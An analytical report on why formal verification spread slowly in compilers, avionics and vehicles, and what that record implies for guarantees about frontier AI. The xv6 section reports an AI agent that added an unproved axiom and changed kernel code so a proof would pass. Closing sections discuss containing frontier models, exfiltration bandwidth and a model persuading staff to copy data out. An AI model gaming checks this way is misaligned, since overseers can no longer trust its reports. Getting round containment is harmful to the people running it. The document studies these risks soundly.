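CompCert's bugs show what happens when a proof's assumptions are wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the random tests mentioned in the first section, which found faults in CompCert only in parts that its proof did not cover.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) later examined the bugs found in CompCert and two of its offshoots. Most were in the last stage, an unverified program that expands and prints the processor's instructions, and none were in the verified parts.

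One group of errors involved registers. Some instructions in CompCert's internal language stand for several real instructions, which may need a spare register for intermediate results. The specification has to list every register these instructions overwrite, but the list was incomplete for several types of processor. The omissions seem not to have produced wrong code, because CompCert never stored anything lasting in the missing registers. But one of those registers can hold the return address, which tells a function where to go when it finishes. If an engineer had added a common optimisation that relies on this address staying intact, the proof would still have succeeded, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place.

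Another fault did produce wrong code. On four types of processor, the unproved program that copies blocks of memory wrongly tested whether two registers were the same. Berard and Kreckel's improvement makes programs faster and also moves most of this copying into the proved part of the compiler, so users have to trust less code.

These errors came from tedious work, many special cases, and two files that people had to keep consistent by hand. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic testing. They found no CompCert bug caused by an error in the proof assistant, although people have discovered about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant itself.

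Assumptions can also fail after the proof is complete. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed had trouble connecting verified code to unverified code. If someone later changes the unverified code, a proof may no longer apply, and the verification tool can't detect this.

A compiler's developers can test their assumptions on a real processor as often as they like, but a vehicle's developers also have to make assumptions about brakes, weather and other people. The HACMS ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly, and every proof about TaxiNet's images relied on simulated pictures. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers need better ways to detect, in service, when a model no longer matches the world. Existing monitors can detect when a machine is breaking its requirements, but they aren't designed to detect such a mismatch.

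Line 14 had fewer such assumptions because it had its own track and platform doors. The developers of Auto GCAS had less need for them because they relied on flight tests with the real aircraft, sensors and pilots.

### Was the problem size?

The difficulty of scaling proofs is a common explanation for the slow spread of formal verification, but it accounts for only part of the problem. If every true theorem came with a proof, seL4 would have been cheap to verify, weapons contractors could have verified each new release, and Reluplex would never have run out of time. But Boeing still couldn't have proved that TaxiNet reads real images correctly, because nobody could have written the theorem. Robotaxi companies wouldn't have gained much either, because the rule for safe following distances that researchers proved years ago covers only a small part of driving.

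A complete definition of a runway image would probably be enormous, and today's tools would struggle to check even a small network against it. Size would therefore still have been a problem for TaxiNet, but engineers would first have had to write the definition.

Size alone is also a poor predictor of the outcome. Matra proved a model of 115,000 lines in the 1990s, while the Stanford version of TaxiNet takes only 128 pixels as input and still has no proof for real images. With ACAS X, stating the right property removed most of the difficulty. Once Jeannin and colleagues worked out when each instruction was safe, they could check even its enormous table in days. The effort of writing and repairing proofs explains fairly well why verified kernels spread slowly, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of proofs about perception and driving.

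### How far splitting a system helps

Some engineers doubt that size is such a problem, even for software. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven users of Dezyne, a language for writing verified embedded software, at companies including Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Each Dezyne component has an interface that describes how it communicates, and a model checker examines each component separately. Four of the seven said the method scaled well. One had always been able to split models until each took only minutes to verify. Another said the main problem was "Am I modelling the right thing?"

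This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and Dezyne's maker, Verum, chose the candidates. The users also ranked scalability among the most urgent research topics. Chiari and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to split a model. Still, 12 of the 29 people in the larger study valued proofs they could divide into parts.

Chiari and colleagues illustrate the Dezyne tool with a cruise control. Dezyne proves within seconds that the cruise control never operates the throttle while the driver is pressing a pedal. But the proof assumes that the pedal sensor, which is outside the Dezyne program, behaves as its interface describes.

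Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, is sceptical about autonomous driving. He argues that despite intensive research, nobody has found a practical automatic way to work out a whole system's properties from those of its parts. HACMS is a partial counterexample. The AGREE tool used in the programme combined the contracts for individual components automatically, but engineers had to write those contracts first.

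For a self-driving car, writing the formal specifications may be the hardest step. Sifakis cites a list of 28 abilities that a Californian research project expects such a car to have, including navigating roundabouts and obeying police officers who overrule the traffic lights. He writes that breaking these down into formal properties "seems to be an unsurmountable problem". For example, the car must respond to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. The vision system's contract would have to define how someone directing traffic differs from someone waving to a friend, and the planner would need a rule for when to follow a stranger's signals.

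Loos and colleagues' motorway proof showed that splitting can work for traffic too, but it covers only following other cars and changing lanes. Sifakis proposes proving what is predictable at design time and leaving the rest to controllers that watch the system and steer it away from trouble.

Dezyne's users and Sifakis may not disagree very much. Engineers who split up a program can design the interfaces between its parts and change them if a proof becomes too difficult, but they can't redesign how people interact with a car, such as when a bystander waves it through a red light.

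## Who requires proof, who pays for it and who gains

Some proofs are feasible and affordable, but nobody commissions them. Whether anyone commissions a proof depends largely on who must be convinced that a machine is safe and who pays if it isn't. In civil aviation, for example, a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until an authority has accepted its software.

### Credit for proof in civil aviation

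Manufacturers usually satisfy the authorities by following DO-178C, the software standard that RTCA published in December 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to level E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D software only 26.

Much of the evidence consists of tracing and coverage. For tracing, engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, and have to explain or remove any code that serves none. Coverage measures how much of the code their tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

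Suppose the thrust reversers may open only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Four tests out of a possible eight are enough:

| Test | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Lever pulled | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the right wheels, and tests 2 and 4 only in the lever. The outcome changes within each pair.

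The DO-333 supplement lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of many reviews and some of the tests. They have to show that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and justify every assumption. Because a proof has no test runs from which to measure coverage, engineers instead show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that no requirement is missing, and that the code does nothing unintended. They still have to run some tests on the real computer.

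The previous standard, DO-178B, treated formal methods as an alternative that each applicant had to justify. Some applicants still used them. *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, by Steven Miller, who worked for Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that later joined HACMS, reports that Airbus used a tool called Caveat to prove properties of significant parts of the A380's flight control and guidance software.

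DO-333 made it easier to submit a proof, but nobody has to submit one. A manufacturer saves money only if the proof replaces tests it would otherwise run. The manufacturer must also qualify the proof tool, which means showing the certification authority that the tool can be trusted. A company that already has test equipment and an approved process may pay for both testing and proof.

### Why tracing and coverage don't fit neural networks

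The program that runs one of the ACAS Xu networks is short. Apart from the loops over the layers, its only branch checks whether a unit is on or off. A single encounter that turns some units on and others off executes every statement and both sides of that branch, so one test can give full code coverage. A network with random weights would run the same code and could reach full coverage just as easily.

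Tracing the network's parts to requirements doesn't work either, because its behaviour depends on about 13,000 weights that nobody chose individually. An engineer can trace the whole network to the requirement to avoid other aircraft, but can't say which requirement a particular weight serves.

The standards bodies recognise the problem. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, explains that people can't directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details to the system's requirements. EASA (2026) also tells other regulators that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves.

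### The machine-learning standard in late 2026

The committee is writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it has two stages. Engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. The second stage builds on DO-178C and its hardware equivalent.

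The draft's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, which excludes software at levels A and B, where failures could kill people. But aviation's system-level rules may allow designers to give a component a lower level if an independent component guards against its failures. A network with a trusted monitor could therefore qualify where the same network alone would not, which would favour Simplex designs.

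Work on the standard is taking longer than planned. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Guidance on example uses and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

European rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on systems that may operate with no person present.

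Neither the committee nor EASA seems likely to make proof compulsory. The committee calls its approach "performance-based", with thresholds for acceptable error. EASA asks for evidence on requirements, data, robustness testing and monitoring in service, and its summary doesn't mention formal proof.

### What three surveys can show

Researchers have surveyed people about the obstacles to formal methods, but mostly people who already knew the methods.

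*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013) reports on interviews with 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, the Army and the FAA. The barriers they raised included education (27 responses), tools (20), scalability (ten) and cost (six). In seven responses, the barrier was that decision makers don't see the advantage over testing, and in four it was that formal methods earn no credit towards certification. Eighteen of the 31 said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years, and two said it had shrunk.

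This survey is the most useful of the three on aerospace institutions, because it included customers and certification authorities as well as contractors. But the organisers chose people with experience of formal methods or a known interest in them, and DO-333 was too new for many to have used it.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 leading experts and received 130 answers. Asked to choose up to 12 limiting factors from a list, 71.5% picked engineers' lack of training, 66.9% the limitations and poor maintenance of academic tools, 46.9% poor integration into certification, and 26.9% high cost without immediate benefit. Only 13.1% thought other approaches to software quality worked better.

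That last figure is weak evidence that the other approaches are worse, since these people have built careers on formal methods. The more informative result is that 38% of them thought engineers could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods. Several cited aeroplanes as an example.

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed a broader group through mailing lists and professional networks between 2017 and 2019. They received 216 answers, half of them from people who had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. Respondents rated scalability the toughest challenge, followed by skills and education. Their main reason for using formal methods was private interest, and regulators were only a minor one. This fits Gleirscher and Marmsoler's observation that standards don't strictly require formal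 methods even for the most critical software.

The respondents rated maintaining proofs the least difficult challenge, although 12 of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed had raised it. The type of tool may explain the difference. Among practitioners, users of theorem provers called maintenance tough more often than users of model checkers, who can simply rerun the tool after a change.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1–2% of the people they reached responded, and the respondents were self-selected. The three surveys are decent evidence of what users and enthusiasts find difficult, but they can't show why managers who have never considered a proof don't ask for one. None of the surveys measured costs.

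### Who pays and who benefits

Researchers have reasons to stop at a prototype. Two-thirds of the experts whom Garavel and colleagues surveyed agreed that academics put too little effort into usable, robust tools, and 61% agreed that they care too much about novelty. In 67 comments, experts said that researchers get little credit or funding for maintaining tools and are rewarded for publications instead. This is fairly good evidence, because many of them were criticising their own profession. Grants may also reward demonstrations over adoption. This is more of an inference, though it fits HACMS and CASE, which both ended in a demonstration and left most of the adoption to later projects.

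For contractors, the best-documented obstacle is the cost of switching tools. Miller points out that once a company has trained hundreds of engineers in one set of tools and the authorities have accepted its process, it needs a very compelling reason to change. One expert in the 2020 survey described company cultures as hostile to anything that "merely" adds quality without producing an immediate product. Contracts may make this worse, because many American development contracts reimburse the contractor's costs, so a company might be paid to repair faults that a proof would have prevented. This is conjecture, as there seems to be no public study of contractors who turned down a proof for this reason.

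Buyers could change these incentives, but few do. The Pentagon is still working out how to require proof in its contracts. RATP was an exception, and so was the US National Security Agency (NSA) when it assessed the AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins processor that runs programs with different levels of secrecy on one chip. Rockwell Collins proved that what happens in one section of memory depends only on the sections allowed to affect it. NSA reviewers compared every line of the chip's trusted low-level code with the model used in the proof, then reran the proof on their own copy of the theorem prover.

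In May 2005 the processor was certified to handle information at every level from unclassified to top secret at once. Miller says the certification rested largely on the proof. The work was probably the most expensive of the company's formal methods projects, but it gave the company something to sell, as the chip became the basis of several security products.

Liability is a weaker explanation than it seems. Experts in the 2020 survey complained that companies escape the consequences of bad development, but this was only their opinion. Software licences do commonly exclude most liability, and a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, further protects American arms makers. Under the ruling, a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew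 about and the government didn't.

Makers of civil aircraft and cars, by contrast, can face very large claims. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification wouldn't have prevented the crashes. Heavier liability might therefore encourage companies to work on their requirements more than on proofs. A European Union directive extending strict product liability to software will soon provide some evidence, as it is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

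Even a company that would bear the cost of a failure may struggle to see what a proof has achieved. Suppose a proof removes a fault that would cause an accident once in 20 years on average. Without the proof, a manager who runs the programme for three years would still have an 86% chance of seeing no accident, so spending the money on something else will usually look like the right decision.

Direct comparisons can make the benefit of verification easier to see. In an Air Force study, two teams checked the same part of a Lockheed Martin drone's flight software. The team using a model checker found 12 errors, while the testing team spent almost 50% longer and found none. Miller acknowledges that the testing wasn't comprehensive, and none of the errors that Lockheed Martin graded could have affected flight safety. The result is good evidence that model checking can find faults cheaply, but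 not that it prevented a crash.

### Why chip makers and Amazon chose formal methods

Chip makers took up formal verification without a regulator having to persuade them. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table built into the chip. Intel couldn't repair the chips with a software update, so it offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that would have paid for nearly 1,600 person-years of proof, compared with 22 for the whole seL4 effort. Intel later made formal verification its main check on the arithmetic in its Core i7 processors, replacing much of the testing.

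Hardware also suits proof because a published standard defines the correct result of a division, and a company can spread the cost of one proof over millions of identical chips. Several experts told Garavel and colleagues that hardware companies have "virtually no gap" between research and practice.

Verification can take less work with experience, as it did for Rockwell Collins's processors. In 1993 and 1994, the company and the research institute SRI proved that 11 instructions of the AAMP5 processor worked as specified, taking 308 hours per instruction. On the next processor, the AAMP-FV, they proved 57 instructions at about 38 hours each. This fall of almost 90% exaggerates the effect of experience, because the AAMP5 total included training and specifications for 108 instructions, most of which were never proved. The AAMP-FV was also simpler, and its designers had made it easy to verify.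 Still, the engineers could reuse proof libraries and methods, and the chip's designers could now write the specifications themselves.

Amazon's incentives resemble Intel's because it runs the software it writes, so it pays when a service fails or loses customers' data. It also chose a method that takes fairly little work. Its engineers could learn to write models in the language TLA+ within a few weeks, and they checked designs rather than proving the finished code correct. In DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, the model checker found a fault that could lose data but appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps, which few testers would have thought to try.

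At Intel and Amazon, the company that pays for verification also keeps most of the savings. In a weapons programme, a research agency may pay for the first proof, but a contractor has to maintain it, and the armed service gets most of the benefit. This probably helps explain why the HACMS tools spread slowly.

Incentives don't explain the lack of verification in self-driving cars nearly as well. Waymo writes its software, runs its own fleet and suffers when a car crashes, so it should have much the same reasons as Amazon to prove whatever it can. The obstacle is more likely to be writing the specification. Better incentives would help most where engineers already know what to prove.

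### Success under other names

Shortly before DO-178C appeared, Miller disputed the idea that industry never adopted formal methods. He argued that the successful ones had become part of ordinary engineering and were no longer called formal methods. Engineers who design aircraft and cars with graphical tools such as Simulink and SCADE call their work "model-based development", though both products offer built-in formal verification. Companies also have less reason than researchers to publicise what they use. An expert in the 2020 survey likewise said that people usually rename a formal methods tool once it succeeds.

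Miller's best example is the software that decides which information appears on each of an airliner's cockpit screens, especially after a component fails. Rockwell Collins automatically translated the engineers' Simulink design into a form a model checker could read. One of the design's five parts had about 10^37 reachable states. The engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions. By the end of the project, the product's own developers were writing properties and checking them after every design change. A decade later, DARPA was still trying to achieve this kind of routine use by ordinary engineers with CASE.

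The strength of this evidence against the pessimists depends partly on what counts as a formal method. Nearly every programmer uses one if type checkers and static analysers count, but success stories are rare if the term covers only full mathematical proof. Garavel and colleagues found that even the experts they surveyed disagreed about the definition. Of those experts, 64% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, and only 3% called it a success.

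The argument is also hard to test, because hidden successes leave little public evidence. And Cofer, who works for the successor to Miller's company, still saw barriers in aerospace in 2026.

Miller's successes mostly involved true-or-false conditions and short lists of options, such as which screen is working. He found some such logic in every system his team examined. Calculations with fractional numbers were much harder. For a program that controlled a drone's rudders and flaps, the team had to replace the numbers with approximations, so it could find errors but couldn't guarantee that none remained. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such calculations, so the methods that worked for cockpit displays are far less useful for checking them.

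## What the record implies for formal guarantees about frontier AI

A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, consists of a neural network and a great deal of ordinary software. A developer who promises a formal guarantee about one could mean any of four things:

- The code that the AI writes meets its specification. Matra and seL4's developers proved similar things about programs that people wrote.
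- The computers and software around the model are secure. HACMS attempted this for a helicopter.
- The network itself has a stated mathematical property, like those that Reluplex proved about the ACAS Xu networks.
- The AI's actions in the world are safe. TaxiNet and self-driving cars are the nearest precedents, and nobody produced such a proof for either.

By late 2026, AI had made proofs about code far easier to produce. It had helped much less with proofs about networks, and very little with proofs about actions in the world.

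### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. The researchers kept these test programs, but had Claude prove what happens on every input up to a set size. The theorems have roughly this form:

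for all inputs x: size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ the test program exits normally on x

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers build into their code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 test programs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

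OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is about 375 times the length of seL4's proof, though "never crashes" is a much weaker property than full functional correctness. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In one case it proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows its published standard.

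The researchers chose their property well, because "doesn't crash" required hardly any new specification. It means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader, and other people had already written the tests. But a program can be wrong without crashing, as when a login program accepts every password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

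The proofs also cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most people run these libraries on Intel-type or Arm processors with a different supporting library, glibc. The Little Bird flew with a similar gap between the proved version and the one in use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close the libraries' gap for Intel-type processors. One difficulty is that glibc is heavily optimised. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the processor the project used, compared with 14 in the simpler RISC-V version. Six weeks after starting, the project published a proof covering an entire run of a small program, including glibc's start-up code. The theorem assumes one specific processor and would still hold if the program crashed before its main part began.

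### A kernel verified in 102 days

A university project gives a better comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-style kernel used in teaching at MIT. Under one of their theorems, if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. The proof had to cover the start-up code, the file system, the interaction of eight processor cores, and power failures at any moment. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to confirm that it does print.

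| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 10,000 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 480,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Proof per line of code | 48 | 240 |
| Work on proof and tools | 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Processor cores covered | One | Eight |
| Proof that programs can't read each other's data | Yes, on some processors | No |

If the two researchers had worked on nothing else for 102 days, they would have spent about 0.6 person-years and verified code more than 20 times as fast as seL4's developers did. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the agents and any help from colleagues. The project isn't entirely independent of Anthropic's project, since Zeldovich worked on both, but outsiders can download the proof and check it.

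The agents were good at writing proofs but poor at choosing intermediate statements to prove. When they worked on the file system, they described every function in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, until the specifications became too long to manage. The researchers had to make them use concepts such as "file" and "directory". In another case, an agent couldn't prove that a function was correct because the function had a bug. The agent didn't notice the bug, and instead changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which the proof checker accepts without proof. The project automatically lists every axiom that the main theorem depends on, which makes this kind of shortcut easy to find.

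The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Galois' earlier assessment, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, also found that Claude could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager".

The effort needed to write formal proofs has fallen similarly in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. But few programs have a specification as short and settled as Fermat's theorem, which fits in one sentence that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries.

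### A sorting routine that loses its data

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof. The specification requires the output to be in order:

for every position i except the last: out[i] ≤ out[i + 1]

The AI writes a routine that destroys the user's data by replacing every number with the first one, so [3, 1, 2, 1] becomes [3, 3, 3, 3]. The theorem is still true for every list and easy to prove, because any two neighbours in the output are equal, so the first is never greater than the second.

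The engineer could add more requirements. The table shows which of them various outputs for [3, 1, 2, 1] would satisfy.

| Output | In order | Same length | Only numbers from the input | Each number appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [3, 3, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last requirement rules out all three wrong answers. Together with the ordering rule, it allows exactly one correct output for any list of numbers. But if the engineer later uses the routine to sort patients by age, the specification doesn't determine whether two patients of the same age stay in their original order. That might matter if the list was in order of arrival.

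A proof checker wouldn't catch these specification mistakes, because every proof in the example would be valid. When proofs took years, the experts writing them studied the specification closely and often noticed such mistakes. An AI can now prove the wrong theorem in minutes, without anyone having studied the specification closely.

### Checking what the user meant

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". For example, when a user asks a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], only the user knows whether the result should be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice.

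Experts can also miss a bad specification. In one study, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

Lahiri's group found this mistake with an automatic check that needs only a few examples of correct behaviour. Applied to the sorting routine, it would work like this:

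1. Take a known correct pair, such as the input [3, 1, 2, 1] and the output [1, 1, 2, 3]. The specification should accept it.
2. Change the output slightly, for example to [1, 2, 2, 3]. The specification should now reject it.
3. The ordering rule accepts the changed output too, so it is too weak.

The check depends on someone supplying correct examples and on the changes resembling real mistakes. Another tool from the group, TiCoder, has the user approve or reject examples on which several AI-written versions of a program give different results. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Lahiri lists handling real software, with its side effects and simultaneous tasks, as an open problem.

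An AI can also misrepresent the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which leading AIs wrote formal models of existing systems. Nearly all the results were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code. When asked to model one widely used program, Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of that program's algorithm.

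Tolmach and Klaus also describe a theorem with an impossible assumption. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that the answer is 51, and it wrote a formal statement that required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and an impossible assumption implies any conclusion, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that customers still need experts, but their examples come from published research.

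The assumptions behind a proof can fail in AI-written software just as they did in CompCert. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having Claude attack it with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the runtime that every Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash an unproved part of lean-zip because the file was labelled as containing several exabytes of data.

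### The computers and software around a model

A developer needs to keep outsiders from stealing the model and keep the model from reaching systems it isn't allowed to use. HACMS had much the same aims for its aircraft, and its methods would probably carry over well. The model can stay unverified, like the camera program on the Little Bird, if the software containing it is sound.

Some useful proofs exist. The xv6 theorem shows that an arbitrary program can't corrupt the kernel, and that a program in the kernel's sandbox can't alter files unless another program has already opened them for it. In August 2026, the company Runtime Verification announced it had proved that the code that unpacks messages in Binder never panics, whatever bytes an attacker sends. Binder is the part of Android that passes messages between programs, and it runs on three billion devices.

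These pieces are far from covering a data centre. A frontier model runs on thousands of processors with ordinary Linux, commercial drivers and networking equipment, and there seems to be no public proof covering all of such a system. xv6 also has no proof that one program can't read another's data, which is the most important property for preventing theft. Even perfect isolation would not stop a model from persuading a member of staff to copy something out for it.

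### Proofs about language models

Existing network verifiers struggle even with transformers of two or three layers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs about a network's performance by first working out how the network does its job. They studied tiny one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a short list.

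Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove how accurate the network is would be to run it on all 64^4 lists, or about 16.8 million. With ten numbers there would be 10^18 lists. But suppose a researcher discovers that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and then copies whatever has the most weight. In simplified form, a proof could use this explanation as follows:

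1. For each pair of numbers, calculate how much more weight the larger one gets. There are only about 2,000 pairs.
2. Take the worst of these results, and calculate the most weight that the three smaller numbers could ever have between them.
3. For each possible largest number, check that the network still gives the right answer with that much interference.

If the check succeeds for 40, for example, the network is right on every list whose largest number is 40. If it fails only for 63, the proof has to count every list containing a 63 as an error, though the network may get many of them right. The proof would still guarantee 93.9% accuracy.

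A wrong explanation of how the network works can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof uses the network's real weights. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy, so Gross and colleagues also used the method to grade explanations.

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the accumulation of small, patternless errors. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the proof has to assume that all the differences add up in the worst way. If 20 parts are each off by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 2, although random errors of that size would mostly cancel out, leaving less than 0.5. Larger networks have more parts, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be worst-case guarantees.

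*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. No one seems to have published a proof of this kind about a commercial language model yet. Such a model would also need a specification. "Returns the largest number" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "never helps someone build a weapon", just as nobody had one for a picture of a runway.

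### Actions in the world

AI agents send emails, change files and spend money. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes them as programmable systems that work from ambiguous instructions in a changing environment, and whose behaviour is probabilistic and only partly specified. It proposes analysing an agent's prompts, plans and tools before deployment to make its behaviour more explicit and easier to govern.

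Some limits on an agent are as easy to specify as a geofence. Suppose a company lets an agent pay bills, but wants a person to approve anything above $1,000. A rule that each payment must be at most $1,000 doesn't work, because the agent could split a $5,000 bill into five. A better rule limits the day's total:

paid today + new payment ≤ 1,000

A monitor between the agent and the bank can enforce a spending limit of $1,000 a day. The total starts each day at zero, and the monitor refuses any payment that would take it past the limit, so the agent can't overspend whatever it does. But the agent could still spend $1,000 a day on fake invoices, and a rule against paying them would require a definition of a genuine invoice. Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper was supposed to handle broader requirements by using models of the world, but ARIA cancelled the work before anyone had publicly tested such a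 gatekeeper on a real system.

### Developers' safety cases

Developers mostly rely on containment, testing and monitoring, and some have begun to organise the resulting evidence into safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

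OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

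This resembles a Simplex design, with the model as the untrusted controller and a shutdown as the backup. A shutdown is a good backup because a stopped training run is about as safe as a stopped metro train. But the isolation matters more than the speed of the shutdown, because a model could send more than four gigabytes in 35 seconds over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second.

Engineers could specify precisely that the training computers have no route to the internet and that an order stops all output within 35 seconds. HACMS used similar specifications for the connections inside its aircraft. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a proof that either protection holds, but proving these two would be a sensible place to start.

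Most of a safety case for a frontier model can't be a machine-checked proof. It has to include, for example, an argument that a model which behaved well in tests will behave well in use. Experts can weigh the evidence for that, but a bad argument may persuade them, whereas a proof checker reliably rejects an invalid proof. However, a safety case can address risks that nobody knows how to formalise.

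### Does AI remove one barrier or several?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. A checker rejects invalid proofs, so it doesn't matter if an AI makes mistakes while searching for a valid one. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, verification can scale, and security might no longer depend on a race to patch vulnerabilities. Tolmach and Klaus reply that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions.

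AI has weakened more than one barrier to verifying ordinary software. It finds proofs, and there are signs that it can repair them too. The xv6 project included repairs that would once have been a major project in themselves. The researchers switched to a more realistic model of shared memory, which affected some especially difficult proofs. One agent was stuck for about two days before a second agent helped to find a workable plan. The researchers later moved the entire proof from one proof assistant to another.

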